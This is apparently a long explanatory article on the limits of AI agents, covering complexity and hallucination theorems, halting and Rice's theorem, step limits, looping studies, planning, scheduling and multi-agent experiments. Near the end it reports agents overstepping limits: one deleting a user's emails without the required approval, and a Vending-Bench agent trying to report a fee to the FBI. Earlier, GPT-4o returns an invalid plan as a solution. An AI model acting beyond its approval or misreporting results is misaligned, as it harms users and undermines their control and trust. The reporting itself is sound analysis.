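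The most important reply for agents is that the experiment tested models without tools. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini River Crossing puzzles in text only. It failed all but the trivial ones, and sometimes labelled solvable puzzles logically impossible. With access to Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it switched to a method that worked after the plan failed in simulation. The older GPT-4o, also with Python, solved puzzles of up to five pairs by systematic search. At 20 pairs, it ran a plausible but flawed plan and returned the invalid result as a solution. These are individual cases rather than success rates, but they suggest that a tool helps most when the model also uses it to check its plan.

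Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to study reasoning, and compare this to a teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand and isn't interested in what software can do. They also ask how a model that can't follow a sequence of steps could be trusted to write complex code. The first point is fair, so their result should not be read as a test of agents. On the second, Lawsen's trials show that a model can write a correct program for a procedure it cannot carry out step by step for long. A system built from many small model calls has since completed more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves without an error.

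The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, defended the Apple paper. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he takes the breakdown at eight disks as a reason to doubt that language models "on their own" could ever reach general intelligence, so his claim does not cover agents with tools.

The Apple results also give little support to Theorem 1. A list of 255 moves takes a few thousand tokens, so the models failed well before they reached any limit on operations. The length of the solution doesn't explain the failures either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 31 moves in the Tower of Hanoi but not 11 in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles were rare in the training data, and warn that computational complexity alone doesn't determine how hard a task is for a model. *LLM Complexity* (2026) gives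 two counterexamples to the idea that the number of tokens a model uses rises with a task's worst-case running time.

Still, models without tools tend to get worse as a computation gets longer. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) compares models with ordinary programs on tasks ranked by the kind of machine they require. The models succeeded less often on tasks that took a program longer to complete, and they were 10,000 to 350,000 times slower than the programs. They also succeeded less often when they reasoned for longer, but this doesn't show that longer reasoning hurts, since harder tasks tend to need more of it.

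### Vishal Sikka's public claim

The argument became widely known through a *Wired* interview with Vishal Sikka, one of the paper's two authors and a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* quotes Sikka as saying of agents, "There is no way they can be reliable." Sikka also agreed that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants.

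In the same interview, however, Sikka limited the result to "a pure LLM" and said that developers can overcome a model's limits by building components around it. Every agent has such components, including its harness. By limiting the result this way, Sikka gave up the part of Theorem 1 about agents and the headline's claim of mathematical proof.

Amit Zavery, an executive at ServiceNow, a software company that sells agents to businesses, responded along these lines. According to The Register's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, he said that the Sikkas' conclusions don't apply to the company's products, in which the language model is only a small component. ServiceNow has a commercial interest in saying so, and giving the model a smaller role doesn't by itself make a product reliable. But Zavery is right that a limit on a model alone doesn't necessarily apply to a system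 that contains one.

Sikka still sees uses for AI. In a speech reported in New Kerala's *Vishal Sikka* (2026), he said that using AI well requires understanding its limits, and gave the example of a public service that AI had helped rebuild 250 times faster.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

The other argument applies regardless of how many operations a model performs. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a hallucination as any answer that differs from the correct one, and prove that models used as general problem solvers must hallucinate. The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument, a technique that also underlies the time hierarchy theorem.

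The first step is to put all models and all possible questions in two numbered lists, which is possible because every program and every question is a finite text. The next step is to choose "correct" answers that disagree with the models. The correct answer to question 1 can be anything except model 1's answer. For question 2, it must differ from the answers of models 1 and 2, for question 3 from those of models 1, 2 and 3, and so on. In the table, each answer is a number, and the correct answer is the smallest number that this rule allows.

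| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every model on the list gets the question matching its own number wrong, along with every later question, so it gets infinitely many questions wrong. Model 3, for example, gets the first two questions right and all the rest wrong. Better training doesn't help, because the improved model is already on the list.

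Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version in which the list includes every program that always produces an answer. No program can then compute the correct answers, because a program that did would be on the list and would have to disagree with its own answers.

Unlike the argument from counting operations, this one covers agents with tools, because a model, its harness and its tools together make up one larger program. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly points out that a second model used to correct the first is also on the list of programs the theorem covers. But that list also includes every calculator, compiler and database. The theorem uses nothing specific to language models, so it gives no reason to trust an agent less than the other software on the same machine.

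The construction also has to count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. If that reply were always acceptable, a program that gave it to every question would never hallucinate, and the theorem would be false. According to Landymore, researchers at OpenAI accept that models will never be 100% accurate but deny that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Landymore objects that popular chatbots hardly ever abstain.

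### How rare the errors can be

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This doesn't follow, because infinitely many questions can together come up very rarely. Suppose question 1 is asked with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it will be asked one of them only about once in a million tries.

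Suzuki and colleagues prove a formal version of this observation. Whatever the correct answers are, and however often each question comes up, there is a training method that makes the probability of a wrong answer as small as desired. The method may fail if the training examples are unrepresentative, but with enough examples, the chance of this is also as small as desired. The diagonal theorem still holds, so the model errs on infinitely many questions.

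The guarantee has conditions:

- The training questions are independent samples from the same distribution as the questions that the model will later receive.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. The researchers note that a weaker condition would essentially do, namely that the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable.
- There are enough examples. To know in advance how many are enough, the developer also needs to know something about how rare long questions are.

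The training method in the proof memorizes the answer to every question in the training data and returns an empty text for anything else. This works because questions beyond some length are rare and there are only finitely many shorter ones, so a large enough sample will contain nearly all the questions likely to come up. But for an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the paper's formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. The paper also shows that no method can do much better without assuming something about the correct answers.

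The theorem shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people see, so the causes must lie in the training data or the algorithms. It does not show that any existing model is accurate. Its training method is not a proposal for real models, which can learn from far fewer examples because real questions have patterns. For example, a model that has learned to read one server's error log can apply much of what it learned to another's.

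For agents, the condition most likely to fail is that the situations they encounter in use follow the same distribution as their training data. Servers differ in their software versions, settings and past repairs, and an agent's own commands can put a machine into a state that no training example contained. These differences may cause frequent errors, and better data may reduce them, but neither theorem predicts how often they occur.

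## Telling whether a task will finish

An agent that has spent three hours on a repair may need ten more minutes or may never finish, and its owner has to decide whether to keep waiting. No program can correctly predict, for every other program, whether it will finish. Several papers apply this result to agents and conclude that nobody can know in advance what an agent will do. Harnesses mostly avoid the prediction by stopping any job that exceeds a limit. An agent can still repeat itself until it reaches the limit, or stop before the work is done.

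### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever finishes. Suppose someone wrote a supervisor that reads any program and its input and always returns the right answer, either "finishes" or "runs forever". A second program could then use the supervisor as a component:

1. Take the text of some program P.
2. Use the supervisor to find out whether P finishes when its input is its own text.
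3. If the answer is "finishes", loop forever. If the answer is "runs forever", stop.

When this second program runs on its own text, it loops forever if the supervisor's answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The supervisor is wrong either way, so no such supervisor can exist.

The proof constructs a program that one particular supervisor cannot judge correctly. A different supervisor may judge that program correctly, but there will be another program that it cannot. The proof does not rule out a supervisor that sometimes answers "unknown". Anyone can confirm that a program finishes by running it until it does, but no general method can recognize every program that will run forever.

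Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to show that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends on a program's behavior and not on how its text is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) gives memory safety and the equivalence of two programs as examples of such properties.

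No tool can always tell whether a program will ever delete a customer database, because that tool could also solve the halting problem. Anyone could take a program that only calculates and add a last line that deletes the database. The new program would delete the database only if the calculation finished, so predicting the deletion would reveal whether the calculation finishes.

Rice's theorem rules out only a tool that gives a correct answer for every program. It allows static analyzers, which sometimes give a wrong answer or none, and proofs about individual programs. It also doesn't apply to questions about a fixed number of steps, such as whether a program finishes within a thousand steps, which can be answered by running the program for that many steps.

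### Claims that an agent's behavior is undecidable

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, argue that predicting what an agent will do is equivalent to the halting problem. In their proof, they imagine an agent instructed to simulate a given Turing machine and carry out a forbidden deletion if the simulation ever halts. A verifier that could always tell in advance whether an agent will break its permissions could therefore solve the halting problem.

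This is correct for agents with unlimited time and memory, which can in principle carry out any computation, but false for a run with a step limit. If the harness ends every run after an hour, someone can find out whether the agent deletes the files in that time by running it for an hour on a disposable copy of the computer.

Such a rehearsal gives an exact answer only if it reproduces the model's random choices and the responses of every outside system. Otherwise it is a single sample, and estimating the probability that the task will finish takes many rehearsals. A rehearsal also covers only one task, not every request the agent might receive. The argument that proves the time hierarchy theorem also shows that no general method is much faster than the rehearsal. These limits can make prediction slow, but more computing time helps with them, while it cannot make an undecidable question decidable.

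Shi and colleagues also conclude that fixed permissions cannot make agents safe, because nobody can know beforehand how an agent will use them. But a harness can enforce a permission without predicting how the agent will use it. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. It is undecidable whether the agent's program will ever exceed its refund limit, but checking a proposed refund only requires comparing its amount with the limit. In McCann's design, programs can only propose actions, and a separate layer allows each one, denies it or refers it to someone with authority.

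The harness can check a destructive action when the agent requests it, even if a harmless action, such as listing files, prepared for it. Shi and colleagues object to step-by-step checks because of such preparation, but scripts are a more serious difficulty. An agent with a shell can ask to run a script, and Rice's theorem applies to the script's behavior even though the request is short. The operating system then has to check each file or network connection that the script tries to open.

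*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) makes the broader claim that any truly autonomous system has undecidable future behavior. Azadi assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, then gives it the goal of simulating a universal Turing machine with its environment as the tape. The agent is therefore Turing complete by assumption, and it needs an unlimited environment. Azadi's first lemma gives the opposite result for a weaker type of machine with finitely many possible configurations, because a program can go through them all to determine whether the machine halts.

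Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues from Rice's theorem that no program can certify without error whether an agent has general intelligence. Majumdar gives every agent a fixed budget of computation, memory, time and tool use, and limits the certifier's budget too, "to avoid trivializing the question by granting unbounded meta-resources". But if extra resources would make the question trivial, the obstacle is limited resources, not undecidability. An evaluator can run the agent on every task in a finite collection of time-limited tasks. For a larger collection, a random sample gives an estimate with a known margin of error. This is weaker than the perfect certificate that Majumdar rules out, but it is what most software buyers accept.

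Every real computer is a finite-state machine, so its halting problem is decidable in principle. If a program takes no outside input and makes no random choices, watching for a repeated state would settle whether it ever finishes. But a machine with 64 GiB of memory has 2³⁹ bits and so 2^(2³⁹) possible memory states, ignoring disk and processor registers, and a repeat could take a number of steps about 165 billion digits long. Decidability in principle therefore doesn't help the machine's owner, and the undecidability of the general halting problem doesn't show that a particular job is unpredictable.

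### How well language models predict termination

Sultan and colleagues tested how often language models can correctly predict whether a program will finish. They used 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, a competition for tools that verify software. Some of the programs are artificial and others come from real code. About two thirds finish on every possible input, and the rest run forever on at least one.

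A model that judged a program non-terminating also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program could follow forever. A verification tool then checked the witness. The competition penalizes wrong answers heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", invalid witness | 0 |
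| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Always answering "terminates" would be correct for about two-thirds of the programs but would lose almost ten points per program on average. Sultan and colleagues therefore took ten answers from each model for each program and submitted a verdict only if all ten agreed. Otherwise they submitted "unknown". With this method, GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have placed them second and third in the competition, behind a specialized tool called PROTON. The smaller Qwen3-32B scored only 225 points with single answers but 2,895 with voting, so most of its score came from withholding doubtful verdicts.

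The models were much worse at proving their verdicts. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" answers and 40.7% of Claude's came with a valid witness. Most of the rejected witnesses were in the right format, but the verification tool did not accept the execution they described. Having to write the witness as a graph may explain some of the gap. On 40 short programs, Claude produced a valid graph 80% of the time, but correctly stated which inputs make the program run forever (for example, "x is negative and y is zero") 87% of the time. The competition requires no proof for "terminates", so someone relying on that verdict can judge it only by the model's past accuracy.

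Scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads running at once. The comparison with PROTON is rough because the competition gives each tool 15 minutes on four processor cores, while the models ran on quite different hardware and answered many times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are 2025 models, so the results probably understate what models can do in late 2026. Sultan and colleagues suggest that language models could enter the 2027 competition.

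This is consistent with Turing's theorem, since even the best models make mistakes or abstain. An agent's job is also harder to predict than a self-contained C program, because the job may depend on a network, a user's reply or another company's server.

### Limits, watchdogs and restarts

A step limit guarantees that a run ends, even when no one could have predicted that it would, but only if every step ends. A cap of 100 actions won't stop a single action that never returns, such as a command waiting for a password, so the harness also needs a time limit on each command.

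A watchdog is a timer that a program must keep resetting while it works. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and the watchdog stops or restarts the program. A long job can therefore continue for as long as it stays active. But an agent that repeats the same failing command for hours is also active, so a watchdog for agents has to check for progress as well as activity.

Restarting a job that hangs can turn an endless wait into a short one. Suppose a job finishes in exactly one minute half the time and otherwise hangs forever, with each attempt independent of the last. Without a time limit, the expected time is infinite. With a one-minute limit and a restart after each failure, the job takes an average of two attempts, or two minutes. The chance that it needs more than ten attempts is about one in a thousand.

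If each attempt is limited to 50 seconds, the job never finishes. Raising the limit to ten minutes gives an expected time of 11 minutes, because on average one attempt hangs before one succeeds.

When nobody knows how long a successful run takes, a fixed limit may be far too short or too long. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a sequence of limits to use instead: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in any unit of time. Through the first 8, the schedule allows eight attempts of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets the same total time. If the best possible strategy takes an expected time T, this one takes at most a constant times T log T. No strategy that works without knowing the running times can improve on that by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

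In the example, a schedule that starts at one minute takes about 2.2 minutes on average. If it starts at one second, it takes about 13 minutes, because it makes many attempts that are too short to succeed. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts*, a 2025 paper on programs that find paths for robots by random search, describes a case in which restarts greatly shortened a search that would most likely have run forever without them. In that case, even 32 or 64 parallel threads were not a practical alternative to restarting.

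Restarts help only if a new attempt has a real chance of going differently, so they do little for tasks on which an agent fails every time. They can also fail when the first attempt leaves behind changes that interfere with the second, as often happens on a live server.

### Agent software without an effective limit

Most agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, provide step limits, but developers don't always use them correctly. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. Its analyzer flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

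One planning program prompts a model for a plan and prompts it again whenever the answer is malformed or fails a check, with no limit on the number of tries. When the model returns an empty answer, an assistant published by NVIDIA adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. Each retry lengthens the text the model must process, so the calls also become more expensive.

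These loops end only if the model eventually produces something acceptable. A limit may also exist but not cover the loop. For example, a cap on one agent's turns doesn't help if an outer loop keeps restarting that agent. Hou and colleagues found that 65 of the 68 loops could run up large bills for model calls, and 19 could fill the context window.

The affected projects make up only 0.7% of the sample, but that is a minimum because the question is undecidable in general and the analyzer misses some cases. Hou and colleagues found seven more by reviewing the alerts of two other methods. They also looked only for loops visible in the code, and excluded agents that stay within a properly limited loop but make no progress.

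Developers can add subtler stopping rules, but the cap is still what guarantees that the loop ends. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a writer agent and a critic agent that improve an answer in rounds. The harness can end the rounds early based on the critic's feedback, the answer's quality and how much the answer is still changing. The proof that the process always ends relies on a final rule that stops the loop unconditionally, not on these signals.

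### How often agents repeat themselves

A limit determines how much a stuck agent can waste, but not how often agents get stuck. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop as a tool call that exactly repeats an earlier one and gets the same result, so the agent learns nothing new. They tested agents on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many rounds of tool calls. In one run, an agent counting groups of servers on a grid found an unvisited server, then repeated the search twice without marking that server as visited.

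Looping was more common when the harness summarized older text to save space. The small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with the full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarized the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens. With full histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of the three Gemini models tested, but its rate nearly tripled in runs with summaries. Agents in ordinary use have context windows much larger than 4,096 tokens, so they summarize less often.

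To test the effect of lost records, Chen and colleagues removed the record of the latest tool call from copies of 300 summarized histories. Qwen3-8B repeated that call 48.8% of the time without the record and 3.3% of the time with it. But lost records don't explain all of the looping. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that was still in its context word for word, and keeping an explicit list of past actions barely reduced looping.

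Runs with loops failed more often than runs without them for all six models compared, with average failure rates of 59.5% and 33.4%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 48% and 12%. This doesn't prove that loops cause failure, because a hard task can cause both.

The researchers' attempt to remove the loops gives better evidence. They trained each model to prefer the action that eventually broke a loop over the action that repeated it. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average number of steps from 15 to fewer than 5, but success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. This suggests that the smaller model's loops mostly wasted time on tasks it would have failed anyway, while the larger model's loops seem to have made it fail some tasks it could do.

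*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, which appears to contradict the link between repetition and failure. It suggests that some repetition is a natural part of exploration. The findings probably differ because the two papers count different things. An agent that edits a program and runs the same test again has repeated a step, but the test may now give a different result, and Chen and colleagues do not count that as a loop.

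The same distinction matters for a harness that tries to detect stuck agents. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, treats an agent as stuck when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. That rule misses an agent that alternates between two useless commands, and it can wrongly flag one that is checking whether a slow installation has finished. Chen and colleagues found that blocking repeated calls and returning the earlier result didn't make Qwen3-8B propose them in fewer tasks. It proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker, compared with 69.8% without it.

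A little randomness may help an agent escape loops of repeated actions. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent tried to open a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox. Success was lower where repeated sequences of actions were more common (correlation −0.69), and these sequences were less common when the agent's observations were noisy. The agent usually broke out of its loops eventually, but often too late to solve the puzzle within its action limit.

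### Stopping too late or too early

Repetition is one of several stopping problems in MAST, a 2025 classification of failures in multi-agent systems from the University of California, Berkeley. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* attributes 15.7% of failures to repeated steps, 12.4% to agents not recognizing when to stop, and 6.2% to stopping too early.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines the last two more precisely. An agent misses a termination if it keeps reasoning or calling tools after producing its final answer. It terminates prematurely if it stops before meeting the task's requirements. The first error is fairly easy to detect from the record of a run. The second is harder to detect because it depends on what the task required, which another language model may have to judge.

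Sometimes the fault is in the software, not the model's judgment. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies problems reported by developers and puts 22.0% of them in a category covering coordination between agents and control of their execution. A user of the AutoGen framework reported that the program kept running after the receiving agent terminated. A user of Flowise, another such tool, reported that a chain of agents stopped after the first agent.

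Stopping runs that are likely to fail also saves time. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The classifiers could predict from the first round of interaction whether a run would fail. Checking at several early rounds saved 1.5 to 8.8 times more computation than the best method with a single check.

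*Last Step Matters* (2026) tested three kinds of uncertainty measure on agents that do long research tasks, with less encouraging results. The measures were of limited use for predicting failure before the end of a run. One reason may be that these agents often abandon one line of search for another, so uncertainty halfway through may not carry over to the final answer. This finding is compatible with the earlier one because the two concern different signals and different tasks. Predictions of failure are statistical, so a harness that acts on them will sometimes stop a run that would have succeeded.

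A harness can also prevent an agent from finishing until it has shown its evidence. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tested a rule under which an agent may declare a task complete only if every required claim in its answer points to valid evidence in the record of the run, and the harness can recompute the claimed value from that evidence. Whether an answer meets this rule is decidable, because the record is finite and the run has already happened.

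In tests with deliberately added stopping faults, the rule allowed no premature, unsupported stops in 66 cases, while a critic-based controller allowed 40. The rule did not make agents noticeably worse at finishing when they should, as they completed 97 of 132 tasks with proper support, compared with 92 under the critic-based controller. But the rule checks an answer only against the record, so an agent can still stop with a wrong answer if a tool returned false information.

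## Planning the work and keeping track of it

Besides knowing when to stop, an agent has to break the job into steps, put them in a workable order and keep track of which ones are finished. Theorems about planning set some of the strongest limits on any part of an agent's job, but they concern finding the best plan or deciding in every case whether a plan exists, and agents rarely need to do either. In long projects, keeping track of the work has often been a bigger problem than finding a plan.

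### Theorems about planning

In classical planning, the world is a list of facts that are each true or false, such as "the disk is full" or "the application is running". Each action has conditions that must hold first and a fixed effect on the facts. The planner is given all the facts at the start, and only its actions change them. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

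Planning is in PSPACE because a program can search for a plan without writing the plan down. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible states, so a plan that never returns to the same state has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The program tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks whether the agent can get from the start to that state, and from there to the goal, each in at most half the steps. It does these two checks one after the other, reusing the same memory, and splits each in the same way. After n splits, each check concerns a single action. The program never stores more than about n states at once, although it may take an extremely long time to run.

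Deciding whether a plan exists is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because the facts can describe a computer's memory and the actions can be the steps of its program. The answer then depends on what that program does.

So unless P equals PSPACE, which almost no complexity theorist believes, no planner is fast on every planning problem. But the plan for repairing the web server had about five steps, and nobody needed to prove it was the shortest.

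Accepting a plan that is good but not optimal can make a hard problem easy. Suppose stacks of blocks on a table must be rearranged into different stacks, one block at a time. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but a simple plan is to put every misplaced block on the table and then build the new stacks. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan must move it at least once, so the simple plan is at most twice as long as the shortest.

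Planning is also easy if no action makes a true fact false or requires a fact to be false. The agent can then take every available action, check which new actions are possible, and repeat until it reaches the goal or no new facts become true. With n facts, this takes at most n rounds. Proving theorems is close to this case, since proving one lemma never makes another unproved. Server repair doesn't fit because installing one package can break another.

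Planning gets harder when the agent can't see the whole state of the world and its actions have uncertain results. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can always decide whether some plan, of any length, reaches the goal with at least a given probability. The result depends on both hidden information and unlimited plan length so, as with the halting problem, it doesn't apply to an agent with a step limit. The number of possible plans can still be enormous, and agents usually avoid searching through them by choosing one step, looking at the result and planning again.

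### Dividing jobs among workers

When several agents share work, the jobs have to be divided among them. Dividing jobs between even two identical workers so that the last job finishes as early as possible is NP-hard. This is partly because job lengths can be very precise. If they are modest whole numbers of minutes, a standard method solves the two-worker problem quickly. The problem remains hard in general when there are many workers or when some jobs have to wait for others.

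Ronald Graham showed in 1966 that a simple rule for assigning jobs comes close to the best possible schedule. The rule takes the jobs in any order and gives the next one to each worker who becomes free. With m workers, the time to finish all the jobs is never more than 2 − 1/m times the shortest possible, or 1.75 times for four workers.

Suppose four agents have twelve one-hour jobs and one four-hour job. If the long job is last on the list, the agents finish the twelve short jobs in three hours. One agent then spends four hours on the long job while the others sit idle, for a total of seven hours. The best schedule starts the long job at once, gives each of the other three agents four short jobs, and finishes everything in four hours. Seven hours is 1.75 times four, so this rule cannot have a guarantee better than 1.75 times the best schedule.

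The proof starts with the job that finishes last. Every worker was busy until that job started, because a free worker would have taken it sooner. The job therefore started no later than the rest of the work divided by m. In the example, the other jobs total 12 hours and there are four workers, so the last job starts within three hours and takes four more. No schedule can be shorter than the total work divided by m, or shorter than the last job, and the bound follows from these two facts with a little algebra.

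Graham's rule works even when the job lengths are unknown. If they are known and no job has to wait for another, starting the longest jobs first improves the guarantee to 1.25 for four workers (4/3 − 1/(3m) for m workers).

The 2 − 1/m bound still holds when some jobs must wait for others, but then the longest chain of dependent jobs limits how much extra workers can help. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system developed mainly at Tsinghua University that turns published mathematics into computer-checked proofs. One of its projects had 30,298 statements, with a longest dependency chain of 458 levels. If every statement took equally long, no number of workers could make the project more than about 66 times faster. In practice, running independent tasks in parallel made it 4.2 times faster. Part of the difference may be because FormaTheoria works one at a time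 on changes that could affect the whole project.

The theorem also assumes that coordinating workers adds no overhead, which is not true for agents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task, because they duplicate context, send each other messages and summarize results when handing them over. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) therefore advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work.

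### Where information gets lost

An agent has a few ways to manage a job that is too long for one context window. Each one condenses the information, and the agent then works from the shorter version.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task list | The goal and what the agent knows so far | Smaller tasks, each marked open or done | Tasks nobody thought of, and dependencies between tasks |
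| Notes in a file | Findings from the current work | Text to read again later | Anything left out, and any later change to the system |
| Summary of old context | The older part of the conversation | A much shorter text | Exact wording, conditions and failed attempts |
| Sub-agent | A prompt describing one task | A final report | Background missing from the prompt, and observations missing from the report |
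| Coordinating agent | Reports from several sub-agents | New assignments | Conflicts between reports, and details needed by another sub-agent |

In the web-server repair, a main agent could ask a sub-agent to find out what had filled the disk. The sub-agent starts with an empty context window, reads thousands of lines of output and reports only that old logs take up forty gigabytes, which keeps the main agent's context short. But if the sub-agent noticed that an auditor's script reads those logs every month and didn't report it, the main agent may delete them.

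Anthropic uses this arrangement for web research. A lead agent plans the search and creates sub-agents that search at the same time. The arrangement suits research because the searches depend little on one another.

Notes and files last longer than a conversation. Bin and colleagues point out that a persistent workspace lets an agent build on its earlier work but can carry an early error into everything that follows. Notes can also become outdated, so one that says "backups work" may have been true when it was written but no longer be true a few days later.

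A summary can drop an instruction as well as a fact. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described telling an agent to suggest deletions from her email inbox and wait for approval. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger a summary of the conversation. By Yue's account, the summary omitted the instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens, and Chen and colleagues' controlled test of summarized histories removed only records of actions. But a model-written summary carries the same risk of losing instructions, which is a good reason to enforce prohibitions through the harness's permissions.

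However, summaries don't always ruin long jobs. FormaTheoria's longest continuous run lasted 9.17 days, and the project compressed its context hundreds of times. It also kept a map outside the conversation that split each large goal into supporting theorems and recorded failed approaches so agents would not repeat them.

### A year of running a vending machine

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep track of a job that has no natural end and no exact test of success. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email, set prices and collected the cash. Each model had five runs, and a single run could use more than 20 million tokens. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 or so tokens, but it had tools for saving and searching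 notes.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for one person who tried the task once. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In one run, it assumed an order had arrived before the delivery came. When it couldn't restock the machine, it decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

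Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between the breakdowns and when the context window filled up, which suggests that lost text was not the main cause. In the restocking case, the agent had the supplier's email but treated a planned delivery as a completed one, and it didn't correct the mistake when the evidence contradicted it.

Andon Labs released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in November 2025. It covers a simulated year, with unreliable suppliers and late deliveries, and scores agents by their final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about $4,970, and Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, averaged about $8,020. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. These models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can manage in late 2026, but they do show that a model can stay in business for a simulated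 year and still earn far less than a good plan would.

### How well agents work together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. Much of the difference arose because the independent agents were told to search only each project's core code, and about half of the group's flaws were elsewhere. Within the core code, both methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

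Writing a program together takes much more coordination than finding security flaws, where a flaw missed by one agent doesn't spoil another's work. In another experiment, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. They submitted their changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the shared version. As the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of pull requests they merged fell, most steeply for the older models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them.

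Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while its agents actually shared code. Assigning roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference. The games were all bad, with confusing interfaces and pacing that didn't account for how fast a person can play, so a high merge rate didn't mean the group had planned a good game.

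A third experiment tested whether agents tell each other what they need to know. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, which together pointed to the right one. Over 400 rounds per model, groups of most models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, while groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, reached about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups did worse because the information was divided among them.

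Identical agents also tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created branches with identical names. Graham's rule avoids this duplication because it assumes a single list from which each worker takes a different job. Groups of agents need software that provides such a list.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest projects agents have completed so far are translations of known mathematics into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems.

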